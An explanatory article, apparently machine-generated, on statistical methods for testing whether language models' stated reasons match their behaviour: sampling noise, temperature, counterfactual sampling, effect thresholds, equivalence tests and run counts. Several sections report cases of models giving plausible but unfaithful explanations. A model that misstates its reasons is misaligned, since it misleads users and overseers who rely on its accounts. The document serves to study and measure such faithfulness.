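# Sampling noise, effect thresholds and statistical power in tests of language models' stated reasons

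## How a stated reason becomes a test, and why the verdict can vary

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a piece of text called the prompt. Hospitals and employers use such models to make decisions or to help people make them. A user who asks why the model decided as it did will nearly always get a fluent answer, but that answer may be wrong. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces a human reader and faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and a plausible explanation can be quite unfaithful.

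*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the true causes of a model's behavior are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them. A tester can instead work out what follows from the stated reason. If the model really decided for the reason it cites, it should behave differently when that reason no longer applies, and running the model again is easy. But a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the tester's intervention, and an unchanged one may hide a real effect.

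### From a reason to a prediction

A *rationale* is a reason, in ordinary language, that a model or an observer gives for the model's behavior. The observer may be another model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares the two main ways models produce rationales, which are post-hoc explanation, where the model answers and then justifies its answer, and chain of thought, where it writes out its reasoning before answering. An observer's rationale can look identical to the model's own.

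A *rationale consistency test* derives a prediction about behavior from a rationale and checks it by running the model. The tester removes or changes the factor that the rationale cites in the prompt, a change called the *edit*. Before running anything, the tester writes down which behavior should change and in which direction. The tester then runs the model on the edited prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues give an example from programming. A user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a short animation script, and the model wrongly claimed that a function named randomNum, given the inputs 10 and 2, returns values from 2 to 9. The real range is 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named max and min, although the arithmetic did not treat them as a maximum and a minimum. The proposed reason for the mistake was that these names had misled the model. If so, giving the parameters the neutral names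 a and b should make the mistake rarer, and in the experiment it almost disappeared.

A check on an explanation must be able to refute it, a requirement that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) lists under independence. Testers therefore have to record the predicted direction of the effect before the test. If they would accept either a rise or a fall, the stated reason is much harder to refute.

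*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) examines systems that use language models to decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. If a system rejects a patient for not having stage IV cancer, for example, it should accept the same patient once the record shows stage IV. The researchers had a language model rewrite rejected patients' records so that the conditions each system had cited no longer held, then ran the system again. A separate model discarded rewrites that it judged invalid. Across six combinations of system and underlying model, the decision changed in between 26.6% and 65.0% of the remaining cases. The researchers conclude that asking for reasons for rejection does not ensure that those reasons drive the decision.

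Some of the failures must come from invalid edits, since a clinician who audited a sample of the edits found only about 80% of them valid. Chance may also explain some of the results. Each case compares one decision before the edit with one after it, so if a system sometimes reverses itself on an unchanged record, some of the reversals are due to chance. Some of the failures to reverse may be too. If an edit raised a system's acceptance rate for a patient from 5% to 45%, the system would still reject that patient in most single reruns.

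### Predicting answers to altered inputs

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017) and Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020) discussed the idea that an explanation should let someone predict what a model will do. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this idea to free-form explanations on altered inputs, under the name *counterfactual simulatability*. Here, a counterfactual is an altered version of the original input, and simulating the model means inferring its answer.

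Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will infer that it would also answer yes for penguins. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. The same explanation would help the reader predict the answers of a model that did say yes for penguins, even though it is false that all birds can fly. An explanation can also be factually correct and still mislead the reader about the model. GPT-4 answered that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca because a BLT contains bacon and people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. That reasoning implies that pork belly should be hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it was not.

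In a slightly simplified version of Chen and colleagues' notation, h(x′) is the output a reader expects from the model on an altered input x′ after seeing the original input, the answer and the explanation. The model's actual output is o(x′). The *precision* of the explanation is the share of altered inputs for which h(x′) = o(x′).

Many explanations imply nothing about a given input. "Omnivores can eat meat" doesn't indicate how the model would answer the question whether pigs can use chopsticks. Chen and colleagues record no expected answer for such an input, call it *unsimulatable* and leave it out of the score. On a set of yes-or-no factual questions, this left only 53% to 59% of the altered questions that language models had written, although those models had instructions to write questions whose answers a reader could guess. Readers sometimes disagree about whether an explanation implies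 an answer. One explanation compared the average lifespans of monkeys and humans. Some annotators thought it showed how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", while others objected that it gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues reduced the disagreement by asking annotators whether the explanation logically entails an answer. A rationale consistency test also needs to exclude edits about which the rationale implies nothing, because an unchanged answer in those cases is not evidence against the rationale.

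The notation treats o(x′) as a single output, which is harmless for a model that always answers a question the same way. Later work has mostly kept this convention but refined the score. A predictor, usually another language model, now guesses the answer once without the explanation and once with it, and the score is the improvement. Hong and Roth found improvements of 18 to 24 percentage points from chain of thought in three small open models, compared with less than 5 from post-hoc explanations.

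Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with one output for each input, and scored explanations by the share of the predictor's errors that they removed. To work out how far inconsistent answers limit that score, they collected many answers to every altered question for two of the models and considered an ideal predictor that always names the model's most common answer. It would reach only 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for gemma-3-27B-it. The measured scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, so inconsistency explains about a third of the shortfall for Qwen and a seventh for Gemma. That is tolerable as an average, but we can infer little from it about any one rationale, because the model's answers to a particular question may be perfectly consistent or nearly random.

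### Why one prompt has many answers

A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, software converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoder picks the next token, commonly by a pseudo-random draw. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

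pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the *temperature*. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens and a high one spreads it out, which can be enough to alter the verdict of a test. Each chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next scores, so a small early difference can carry the reply to another conclusion. One prompt therefore has a whole distribution of replies. A single sampled reply is a *run*. The *behavior rate* is the probability that a run shows the behavior in question, and a tester estimates it by the share of runs that do.

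At temperature zero the decoder always takes the top-scoring token instead of sampling at random, but its output can still vary. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how that order depends on which other requests share a batch on the server. When two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding difference can change which one scores higher. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs at temperature zero roughly a quarter of the time, and llama3.1-8b did so less than a tenth of the time. Many of those outputs may differ only in wording, so the decisions in them may have varied less.

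Testers cannot choose the temperature with some current models. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the temperature setting and the request for token probabilities unless they have turned off the model's reasoning, which they cannot do with GPT-6 Astra. To measure Astra's behavior rate, testers have to sample runs and count how often the behavior occurs.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, conclude that a single run is not definitive evidence about faithfulness, because the answer and the explanation can both vary for the same input. They list sensitivity to trivial changes of wording, such as a missing comma, as a separate source of variation.

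### One answer before and one after

In an invented example, an employer uses a model to screen job applications. Given one applicant's file, the model shortlists the applicant in 70% of runs and cites a nursing certificate as the reason. The edit removes only the certificate from the file. The prediction is that the model will then shortlist the applicant less often. The *shift* is the behavior rate on the edited prompt minus the rate on the original, in percentage points, so a fall from 70% to 50% is a shift of −20 points.

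The tester runs the model once on the original prompt and once on the edited prompt, and gets yes, then no. A difference between two such runs is called a *flip*. This one can appear to confirm the stated reason even if the certificate has no effect. If the rate of yes answers stays at 70%, the chance of getting yes, then no is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, compared with 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 if the edit lowers the rate to 50%.

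| Original, then edited | Edit has no effect (70%, then 70%) | Rate really falls (70%, then 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| yes, no | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| no, yes | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| no, no | 0.09 | 0.15 |

"Yes, then no" is only 1.67 times as likely when the certificate matters as when it does not. A tester who started with even odds could reasonably move to 62.5% in favor of the rationale, which is too weak to settle the question. "Yes, yes" would move the same tester down to about 42%. In practice the tester will usually start from a run in which the model shortlisted the applicant, because that run produced the rationale. The ratio is still 1.67 in that case, since the chance of a no on the edited prompt is 50% if the certificate matters and 30% if it does not. Counting flips in both directions gives even weaker evidence, because they occur 50% of the time if the rate falls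 and 42% of the time if the edit does nothing.

The *null hypothesis* is the claim that the edit has no effect, which here means that the model shortlists the applicant in 70% of runs with or without the certificate. The *significance level* is the chance of declaring a shift when the null hypothesis is true, and the tester fixes it before the test, often at 5%. Someone who treats one "yes, then no" as proof of a shift has a significance level of 21% in this example, without having chosen it. That level depends on the behavior rate, which the tester does not know, and reaches 25% when the rate is 50%.

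*Power* is the chance that a test detects a real shift of a given size. The single pair of runs has 35% power to detect the fall from 70% to 50%, so it misses the effect about two times in three. More runs can improve both figures at once.

A *confidence interval* is a range of shifts compatible with the data. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true shift. If the model shortlisted the applicant in 14 of 20 runs with the certificate and 10 of 20 without it, the estimated shift would be −20 points, and the usual approximation would give an interval from about −50 to +10. After only one run, in which the answer was yes, the exact 95% interval for the behavior rate itself would be 2.5% to 100%.

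To judge the stated reason, the tester also needs an *effect threshold*, the smallest shift that will count as confirming it. Suppose the threshold is a fall of 10 percentage points. A *false confirmation* is a verdict that the prediction held when the true shift is zero or below the threshold. For example, the tester sees a yes, then a no, and concludes that the certificate mattered, but the rate has only fallen from 70% to 67%. The null hypothesis of no shift is false here, but the verdict is still wrong because the fall is smaller than 10 points. A *false refutation* is a verdict that the prediction failed when the true shift meets the threshold. For example, the rate has fallen from 70% to 50%, but the run on the edited file gives a yes, and the tester concludes that the model misreported its reason. At that rate, a tester who starts from a yes and relies on one further run will make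 this error half the time.

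## What a reason predicts about a distribution of answers, and how large a change should count

In the hiring example, the model shortlists the applicant in 70% of runs with the nursing certificate and 50% without it. Suppose it has answered yes to the original file. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the question of whether that answer would have been no without the certificate, and what a tester must do depends on the interpretation.

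### Fresh samples or the same random draws

Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, treats the reply the model might have given to the edited prompt as a draw from that prompt's distribution, independent of its reply to the original. So the tester runs the model on the edited prompt enough times to estimate the distribution. In the example, the model that answered yes would have had a 50% chance of answering no to the edited prompt.

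Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, argue that a fresh run is not a true counterfactual, because it changes the random draws along with the text. They want the sampler to behave exactly as it did the first time. To make this possible they write the sampler as a fixed rule that takes random numbers as input. If pᵢ is the probability of token i, the rule draws a number uᵢ for each token from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token for which

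log pᵢ + uᵢ

is largest. This selects every token exactly as often as its probability requires. A tester who has kept the random numbers can edit the text, let the model compute new probabilities and apply the old numbers to them. The original token then wins again unless the edit has made it less likely relative to some rival. For example, if A and B have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and the draw gives A, the same draw will still give A after an edit that changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3.

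Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use the same rule for texts whose random numbers nobody kept. They work backward from the text to random numbers that could have produced it. Their experiments change the model, not the prompt, but the method also applies to prompt changes. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), for instance, replays recorded numbers after putting a new target score into the prompt, to generate a better or worse version of a student's writing.

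Sampling afresh requires only the ability to run the model. Holding the draws fixed also requires control of the sampler or access to the model's token scores, which rules out most popular commercial models. Reusing the random seed does not always keep the draws fixed. When Chatzi and colleagues regenerate a reply from the middle, the input has a different length, so the random numbers no longer line up with the same tokens.

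Beckers also has objections of principle. If the sampler takes its seed from the clock and we use the actual random numbers, the model's reply to another prompt may differ between Tuesday and Wednesday, though the day has nothing to do with the question. A deeper problem is that the behavior rates do not determine what would have happened in a particular run. With rates of 70% and 50%, anywhere from 29% to 71% of the original yeses would have become noes, depending on how the sampler turns random numbers into answers. The Gumbel rule gives 29% if the answer is a single token, since it never turns a no into a yes when the edit has made yes less likely. Beckers constructs a case in which one sampler makes a changed answer certain and another makes it impossible, with identical rates. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that the choice of sampler matters and defend theirs by precedent and simplicity.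 Beckers objects that it favors answers close to the original, which is the wrong bias when looking for edits that change the answer.

Most of this dispute doesn't affect a rationale consistency test. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that sharing random numbers between two sets of runs changes only how the runs pair up. The rates in each set and the shift between them stay the same, but sharing can reduce the noise in the estimated shift. In the paper's comparisons of different models on the same questions, it reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%. In the certificate example, with one-token answers, it would cut the variance of the estimated shift by about two thirds.

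Even with fixed random draws, a single comparison can mislead, because an edit that nobody would cite as a reason can change the outcome. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed the name to Maeve in the first sentence, and regenerated the rest with the same random numbers. The new story began the same way but ended with a reunion of lovers, whereas the original had a lonely ending.

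### Five criteria and three shifts

Suppose three edits change behavior rates from 50% to 52%, from 2% to 4%, and from 90% to 40%, each in the direction the rationale predicted. To set the effect threshold, a tester could accept any detectable change, require the most common answer to change, or require a minimum shift of, say, 10 percentage points.

The tester could also require that the edit remove a minimum share of the behavior, say half. If the rate falls from p₀ to p₁, that share is (p₀ − p₁)/p₀. If the rate rises, the tester can use (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, the share of the higher rate that disappears on returning to the original prompt. Another option is to require a minimum change in the odds, p/(1 − p), such as a doubling or halving.

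| Criterion | 50% to 52% | 2% to 4% | 90% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any detectable change | Yes, with enough runs | Yes, with enough runs | Yes |
| New most common answer | Only from a tie to a bare majority | No | Yes |
| At least 10 points | No (2) | No (2) | Yes (50) |
| At least half the behavior | No (4%) | Yes (50%) | Yes (56%) |
| Odds at least double or halve | No (factor of 1.08) | Yes (2.04) | Yes (13.5) |

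The fall from 90% to 40% counts under all five. The rise from 2% to 4% counts under only some of them, and the right choice depends on the behavior. If the behavior is dangerous medical advice, a doubling matters a great deal to a company that serves millions of users. A threshold in percentage points has a worse defect for rare behaviors, because a behavior that occurs in 2% of runs can fall by at most 2 points. A 10-point threshold would therefore rule out every reason given for that behavior, even one whose removal eliminated it.

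*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) shows that, under two conditions, the share removed equals the probability that a particular instance of the behavior would not have occurred without the cause. In the certificate example this is 20/70, or 29%, the same figure that the Gumbel rule gave. The first condition is that no hidden factor influences both the supposed cause and the behavior, which a tester ensures by making the edit. The second is that the cause does not prevent the behavior in any run, which a tester cannot establish from the two rates.

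The share removed also depends on which answer the tester calls the behavior. If an edit to the prompt raises refusals from 2% to 4%, compliance falls from 98% to 96%. Restoring the original prompt removes half of the refusals, but the edit removed only about 2% of the compliance. The odds change by the same factor either way, but they make tiny shifts near 0% or 100% look very large. For example, a move from 99.9% to 99.99% multiplies the odds by about ten.

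Researchers who can read a model's token probabilities often measure changes in probability as ratios without discussing the choice. *LIFT* (2025), which trains models to reason more faithfully, scores a reasoning step by how far the answer's log probability drops when the step changes. On that scale, a drop from 4% to 2% (0.69) counts for nearly as much as a drop from 90% to 40% (0.81).

The size of a measured effect also depends on temperature. For a one-token yes-or-no answer, the formula for token probabilities implies that the logarithm of the odds is (z_yes − z_no)/T, so halving the temperature squares the odds. An edit that lowers the rate of yes from 90% to 60% at temperature 1 would lower it from about 99% to 69% at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero the answer would be yes both times, and the test would miss the effect. A different edit that lowers the rate from 55% to 45% at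 temperature 1 would change the answer from always yes to always no at temperature zero. In effect, a test at temperature zero counts only changes in the most common answer, whatever threshold it was supposed to use.

### Why statistical significance is not enough

The smallest change a test can detect depends on the number of runs, so a tester who accepts any detectable change avoids choosing a threshold but may end up counting very small changes. With 100,000 runs on each prompt, a rise from 50% to 51% would be about four and a half standard errors from zero. That would be very strong evidence of a shift but very weak support for the claim that the model answered as it did because of the factor removed.

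We also can't expect irrelevant edits to have an effect of exactly zero. Smiley, Glazier and Shoda (2023) note in *Null regions* that an experimenter can hardly ever change only one variable. For example, deleting a certificate also shortens the file and moves the lines below it. If most edits have some small effect, a tester with enough runs will confirm almost any rationale that gets the direction right. Collecting more data would then make false explanations easier to confirm, when it should help rule them out.

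Requiring only that the observed shift exceed the threshold rewards small tests, because chance produces larger shifts when there are fewer runs. If the true rate is 70% on both prompts, a tester who does ten runs on each will see a fall of 10 points or more about 40% of the time. With a thousand runs on each, this would almost never happen. Smiley and colleagues make the same criticism of preregistered studies, where researchers do better with fewer participants if an observed effect above the minimum counts as success.

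### Taking the threshold from the wording

The tester should therefore define the threshold in terms of the true shift and set it before the test. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, observes that studies of the internal parts of neural networks often use an arbitrary cutoff to sort continuous effects into causes and non-causes. A reason stated in ordinary language gives the tester a better basis for choosing a threshold, because it implies something about how large the effect should be.

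Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe a case from physiology in which the threshold comes from the proposed explanation. A drug halves the force of a muscle, and the proposed explanation is that it makes the muscle more acidic. Earlier work suggests that halving the force would take a pH change of about 0.3 units. The experimenters can therefore decide in advance that a change of less than 0.1 units is too small to explain the loss of force. If the measured change is clearly smaller than that, they have to look for another mechanism, even if the drug makes the muscle slightly more acidic.

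"Mainly because of the certificate" suggests that removing the certificate should eliminate more than half of the behavior, lowering the rate from 70% to below 35%. But if the model also shortlists 20% of applicants whose files are nearly empty, the certificate can account for at most the 50 points above that floor, and "mainly" would require a fall to below 45%. Either reading is defensible, and the tester has to choose one before running the model.

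"Partly because" is a much weaker claim. A reasonable minimum is a shift larger than irrelevant edits produce. The tester can delete other lines of similar length, such as a hobby or a postal address, and set the threshold above the resulting shifts. This adapts the "ambient noise level" of Smiley and colleagues, who recommend it only when nothing else suggests a threshold.

A bare "because" is the hardest to translate into a predicted rate. It could mean that the model would usually have rejected the applicant without the certificate, which is the criterion based on the most common answer. A fall in approvals from 70% to 55% would then refute the rationale, even though the certificate clearly had some influence. Or it could mean only "partly because". Ordinary speakers do not attach numbers to these words, and two careful testers could disagree. One remedy is to ask whoever gave the rationale,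 including the model, to predict the rate on the edited prompt. Beckers similarly suggests asking a model how it would respond to an altered prompt and comparing its answer with samples.

Another remedy is to report the verdict at several thresholds, since the exact threshold matters little if the verdict stays the same. CHIVE, a project that automates such tests for behavior found in real conversations, uses 15, 30 and 50 points. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) treats differences of less than 5 points between certain models as negligible because the gaps between its groups of models are 30 to 48 points. It repeats the analysis with thresholds of 3 and 7 points.

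### Confirmed, refuted or undecided

Once the tester has a threshold, they can compare it with a confidence interval for the shift. The prediction is confirmed if the whole interval lies beyond the threshold and refuted if it all falls short. If the interval contains the threshold, the test is inconclusive. Smiley and colleagues show that several statistical tests with different names all amount to this comparison.

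The table applies the rule to the certificate, with a threshold of a 10-point fall and 95% intervals from the usual approximation.

| Runs on each prompt | Observed rates | Interval for the shift | Significantly different from zero? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70%, then 50% | −50 to +10 | No | Undecided |
| 200 | 70%, then 50% | −29 to −11 | Yes | Confirmed |
| 200 | 70%, then 60% | −19 to −1 | Yes | Undecided |
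| 200 | 70%, then 67% | −12 to +6 | No | Undecided |
| 10,000 | 70%, then 67% | −4 to −2 | Yes | Refuted |

In the last row, a tester who looked only at significance would have confirmed the rationale because of a 3-point fall. In the fourth row, a tester who took "not significant" to mean "no effect" would have made the opposite mistake and rejected the rationale, although the data are compatible with a 12-point fall.

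If the true fall is smaller than the threshold, the rule will produce a false confirmation in at most about 2.5% of tests, because the 95% interval misses on that side no more often than that. The same limit holds for false refutations. But many tests will end undecided. If the true shift lies exactly on the threshold, about 95% of tests will be undecided, however many runs each one includes. An undecided result is still better than a forced verdict. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, uses the same three outcomes for an agent's success rate. If the required rate is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 90% of 200 trials only just passes, because the lower end of its interval is barely above 85%.

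The guarantee does not hold if the tester picks the threshold after seeing the interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) takes this limit into account when reporting results that showed no clear effect. It gives the smallest margin that the data could support and describes this as a bound on what the data exclude, which is a weaker claim than that the effect is negligible. Where the bound is too wide to be useful, the paper treats the result as inconclusive.

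### When the reason predicts no change

Some rationales predict that an edit will make no difference. If a model claims that an applicant's age played no part in its decision, then changing the age from 58 to 35 should not shift the behavior rate. But no experiment can show that a shift is exactly zero. *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* explains that an interval that includes zero also includes values on either side of it, so the data are always compatible with some effect.

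An *equivalence test* instead checks whether the shift is too small to matter. The tester first chooses a margin, say 5 points in either direction. In the standard procedure, the tester then tries to reject both the hypothesis that the true shift is +5 points or more and the hypothesis that it is −5 points or less. Rejecting both leaves only shifts inside the margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) sets out this procedure for psychologists. If each test has a significance level of 5%, the procedure amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

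Suppose the model shortlists the applicant in exactly 70% of runs at either age. With 200 runs on each prompt, the 90% interval is −7.5 to +7.5 points, and the claim that age played no part remains undecided. With 1,000 runs, the interval is −3.4 to +3.4, which is within the 5-point margin, so the claim passes. Tomek and colleagues stress that a claim can pass even when the shift is statistically significant. If 10,000 runs on each prompt gave 68% at 58 and 70% at 35, the tester would have good evidence both that there is a small penalty for age and that it is below 5 points. Whether an employer may ignore a two-point penalty is a question about fairness, which the tester has to settle when setting the margin, before running the test.

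Pooling many applicants can also produce an average effect near zero because individual effects cancel. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) makes this point about simulations of human subjects. If the younger age helps some applicants and hurts others equally, the pooled rate will not change, even though age influenced each decision.

### When either of two reasons is enough

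The rules so far assume that removing a real reason changes the behavior, but this assumption can be false even with unlimited runs. Mueller cites a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If a cause is whatever makes a difference when removed, then neither rock broke the bottle, because it would still have broken without either one of them. Philosophers call such an outcome *overdetermined*.

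Suppose the applicant has both a nursing certificate and ten years of hospital experience, and either alone is enough for the model. Removing the certificate leaves the rate at 70%, so an equivalence test will show that the shift is negligible, and the tester will declare the rationale refuted. The result would be the same if the model ignored certificates. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to run the model on files with both qualifications, with each one alone, and with neither.

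| File contains | Rate if either is enough | Rate if only experience counts |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate and experience | 70% | 70% |
| Experience only | 70% | 70% |
| Certificate only | 70% | 20% |
| Neither | 20% | 20% |

Removing the certificate compares the first two rows, which are identical in both columns. The difference appears when the certificate is the only item. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes an older measure, *sufficiency*, that makes this comparison by keeping only the text that the rationale cites and recording how far the score of the original answer drops. The last row is also needed, because if the model shortlisted 70% of applicants with neither item, any text would seem sufficient.

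Mueller likewise recommends adding a suspected cause where it is absent, removing it where it is present, and testing combinations. Each additional factor doubles the number of combinations, so a tester with ten candidate reasons would need 1,024 versions of the file to cover them all and will have to search selectively. Multiple causes also complicate tests that delete steps from a model's written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges that if a model had several independent routes to an answer, its reasoning would appear not to affect the answer, because deleting one step leaves the other routes intact.

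How often this happens is uncertain. Mueller notes that redundancy is common among models' internal components, but that several causes usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. Partial redundancy can still mislead a tester. If removing the certificate lowers the rate from 70% to 66% because experience makes up for most of the loss, a tester using a 10-point threshold will reject a reason that would have mattered greatly in another applicant's file.

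Even with all four files, the rates can show that the certificate could have produced the decision, but not whether the certificate or the experience actually did. Suppose the model shortlists anyone with a certificate and considers experience only when there is none. The certificate alone would then have produced the original decision, yet the four rates would be the same as in the column where either item is enough.

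## How many runs a verdict needs

A tester can estimate how many runs a verdict will take before the first run, using the two behavior rates they expect and how often they are willing to be wrong. Testers often skip this calculation. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) looked at studies that send a model the same prompt repeatedly to see which brands it recommends. These studies used between 5 and 40 runs, a number chosen by budget or intuition. In Żatuchin's simulations, five runs detected even a large difference only 15% to 19% of the time, and reaching 80% power took 15 to 25 runs. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, since some results in the first version came from synthetic data. The simulations used counts of brands, and a count usually carries more information than the yes or no that a rationale consistency test gets from each run.

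### The standard error of a shift

Suppose the tester scores a run 1 if it shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. If the behavior rate is p, the score has variance p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. The average of n independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/n. To estimate the shift, the tester subtracts one average from the other, and the variances of independent averages add. With n runs on each prompt, the standard error of the estimated shift is therefore

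SE = √[ p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n ],

where p₀ is the rate on the original prompt and p₁ the rate on the edited one. If removing the certificate lowers the shortlisting rate from 70% to 50%, 20 runs on each prompt give a standard error of 15 points, which is nearly as large as the shift itself.

Żatuchin objects to treating runs as independent, because the tokens within a reply depend on one another and all the replies share a prompt. This matters little for a test of a single prompt, because the tester scores each reply once, as a whole, and one reply doesn't influence the next. Changes to the model are a more serious problem. If the provider updates the model between the runs on the original prompt and those on the edited one, the tester will mistake the update's effect for the edit's. Alternating the two prompts guards against this.

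### From the standard error to a number of runs

At the 5% significance level, the tester declares a shift when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true shift is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate will fall short of that line half the time, so the power is only 50%. For 80% power the true shift has to lie another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in total. Setting the shift equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

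n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)².

*Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives the same formula for comparing two means, with the two variances in place of p(1 − p). Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) use a slightly different version for two proportions in *Statistical primer*. It computes the significance cutoff from the average of the two rates, because the rates are equal under the null hypothesis.

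| Behavior rates | Shift in points | Runs on each prompt | With the averaged rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 52% | 2 | 9,804 | 9,806 |
| 2% and 4% | 2 | 1,139 | 1,141 |
| 55% and 45% | 10 | 389 | 392 |
| 70% and 50% | 20 | 91 | 93 |
| 65% and 35% | 30 | 40 | 43 |
| 90% and 40% | 50 | 11 | 14 |

The formula squares the shift, so, as Hickey and colleagues point out, halving the effect quadruples the sample needed. A tester limited to a fixed number of runs can use the same approximation to calculate power. For the fall from 70% to 50%, it gives 15% power with 10 runs on each prompt, 26% with 20 and 55% with 50.

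A rationale implies which way the answer should shift, so the tester may use a one-sided test, which ignores shifts the other way. That replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and reduces the 91 runs to 72. If the tester controls the sampler and the answer is a single token, using the same random draws for both prompts would instead reduce the 91 runs to about 32.

However, 91 runs are enough only to show that the shift is not zero. If the effect threshold is a fall of 10 points and the true fall is 20, each prompt needs 362 runs for an 80% chance that the whole confidence interval lies above 10 points.

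These numbers are larger than those in research on AI agents because a run there is a pass through a whole benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that 9 runs per agent are enough to detect an improvement of 2 points with 80% power. An agent's score varies by only about 1.5 points from one pass to the next, whereas a single yes-or-no answer with a rate of 50% has a standard deviation of 50 points.

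### Where the normal approximation fails

The formula assumes that the estimated shift follows a normal distribution. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this approximation only when there are enough runs, and a common rule is to have at least 30 in each group. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) consider that too few. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 yes-or-no results and true rates anywhere between 0% and 100%. Even with 100 results, the usual 95% interval for a single rate contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. With small samples, the interval for the difference between two rates also contained the true difference well under 95% of the time.

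The usual interval fails most obviously near 0% and 100%. If a model shows a behavior in none of 10 runs, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as though 10 runs had proved that the behavior never happens. The *Wilson interval* avoids this by computing the standard error separately for each candidate rate and keeping the rates that are compatible with the data. Here it runs from 0% to 28%.

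A Bayesian interval gives nearly the same upper end. The tester starts by treating every rate as equally likely, and after S yeses in N runs, the rate follows a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution. To compare two prompts, the tester draws many random values from each prompt's distribution and subtracts one set from the other. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this for small samples and provide the few lines of code needed.

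The Bayesian method also gives the probability that one rate is higher than the other. If the model shortlists the applicant in 7 of 10 runs with the certificate and 5 of 10 without it, the probability that the certificate raises the rate is 81%. The calculation assumes, before any runs are counted, that the two rates are unrelated, so a tester who knows that most edits barely change a model's behavior should be less than 81% confident.

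*Fisher's exact test* does not use the normal approximation. It holds the total number of yeses fixed and calculates how often randomly assigning the answers to the two prompts would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Its false positive rate never exceeds the chosen significance level, but Bowyer and colleagues note that it is overly conservative in small samples, which reduces its power. For the fall from 90% to 40%, the formula gives 11 runs on each prompt. Fisher's test has an exact power of 56% with 11 runs per prompt and 83% with 17.

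### Ten runs on each prompt

Ten runs with the certificate and ten without it have few enough possible results to list. For each number of yeses on the edited file, the table shows the minimum number needed on the original file for the fall to be significant at the 5% level by Fisher's test.

| Yeses out of 10, edited file | Yeses needed, original file | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 |
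| 1 | 7 | 60 |
| 2 | 8 | 60 |
| 3 | 9 | 60 |
| 4 | 10 | 60 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 6 or more | impossible | – |

If the true rates are 70% and 50%, we compute the power by multiplying the two probabilities in each row and adding the products. For example, the edited file gets exactly 3 yeses with probability 11.7%, and the original file gets 9 or more with probability 14.9%, so that row contributes 1.7%. The total is 5.4%. Including the 0.03% chance of a significant rise, in the wrong direction, brings the power to about 5.5%, so the tester will miss a real 20-point effect about 19 times in 20.

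The normal-approximation formula in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives 14% power, which is much too high for Fisher's test, mostly because that test is so conservative with ten runs. If the rate is 70% on both prompts, it finds a shift only 1.2% of the time, well below the nominal 5%. A less conservative test, which divides the observed difference in rates by a standard error based on the averaged rate, would have 13% power. Ten runs are too few to test for a 20-point shift with any reasonable choice of test.

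### Significant results that exaggerate

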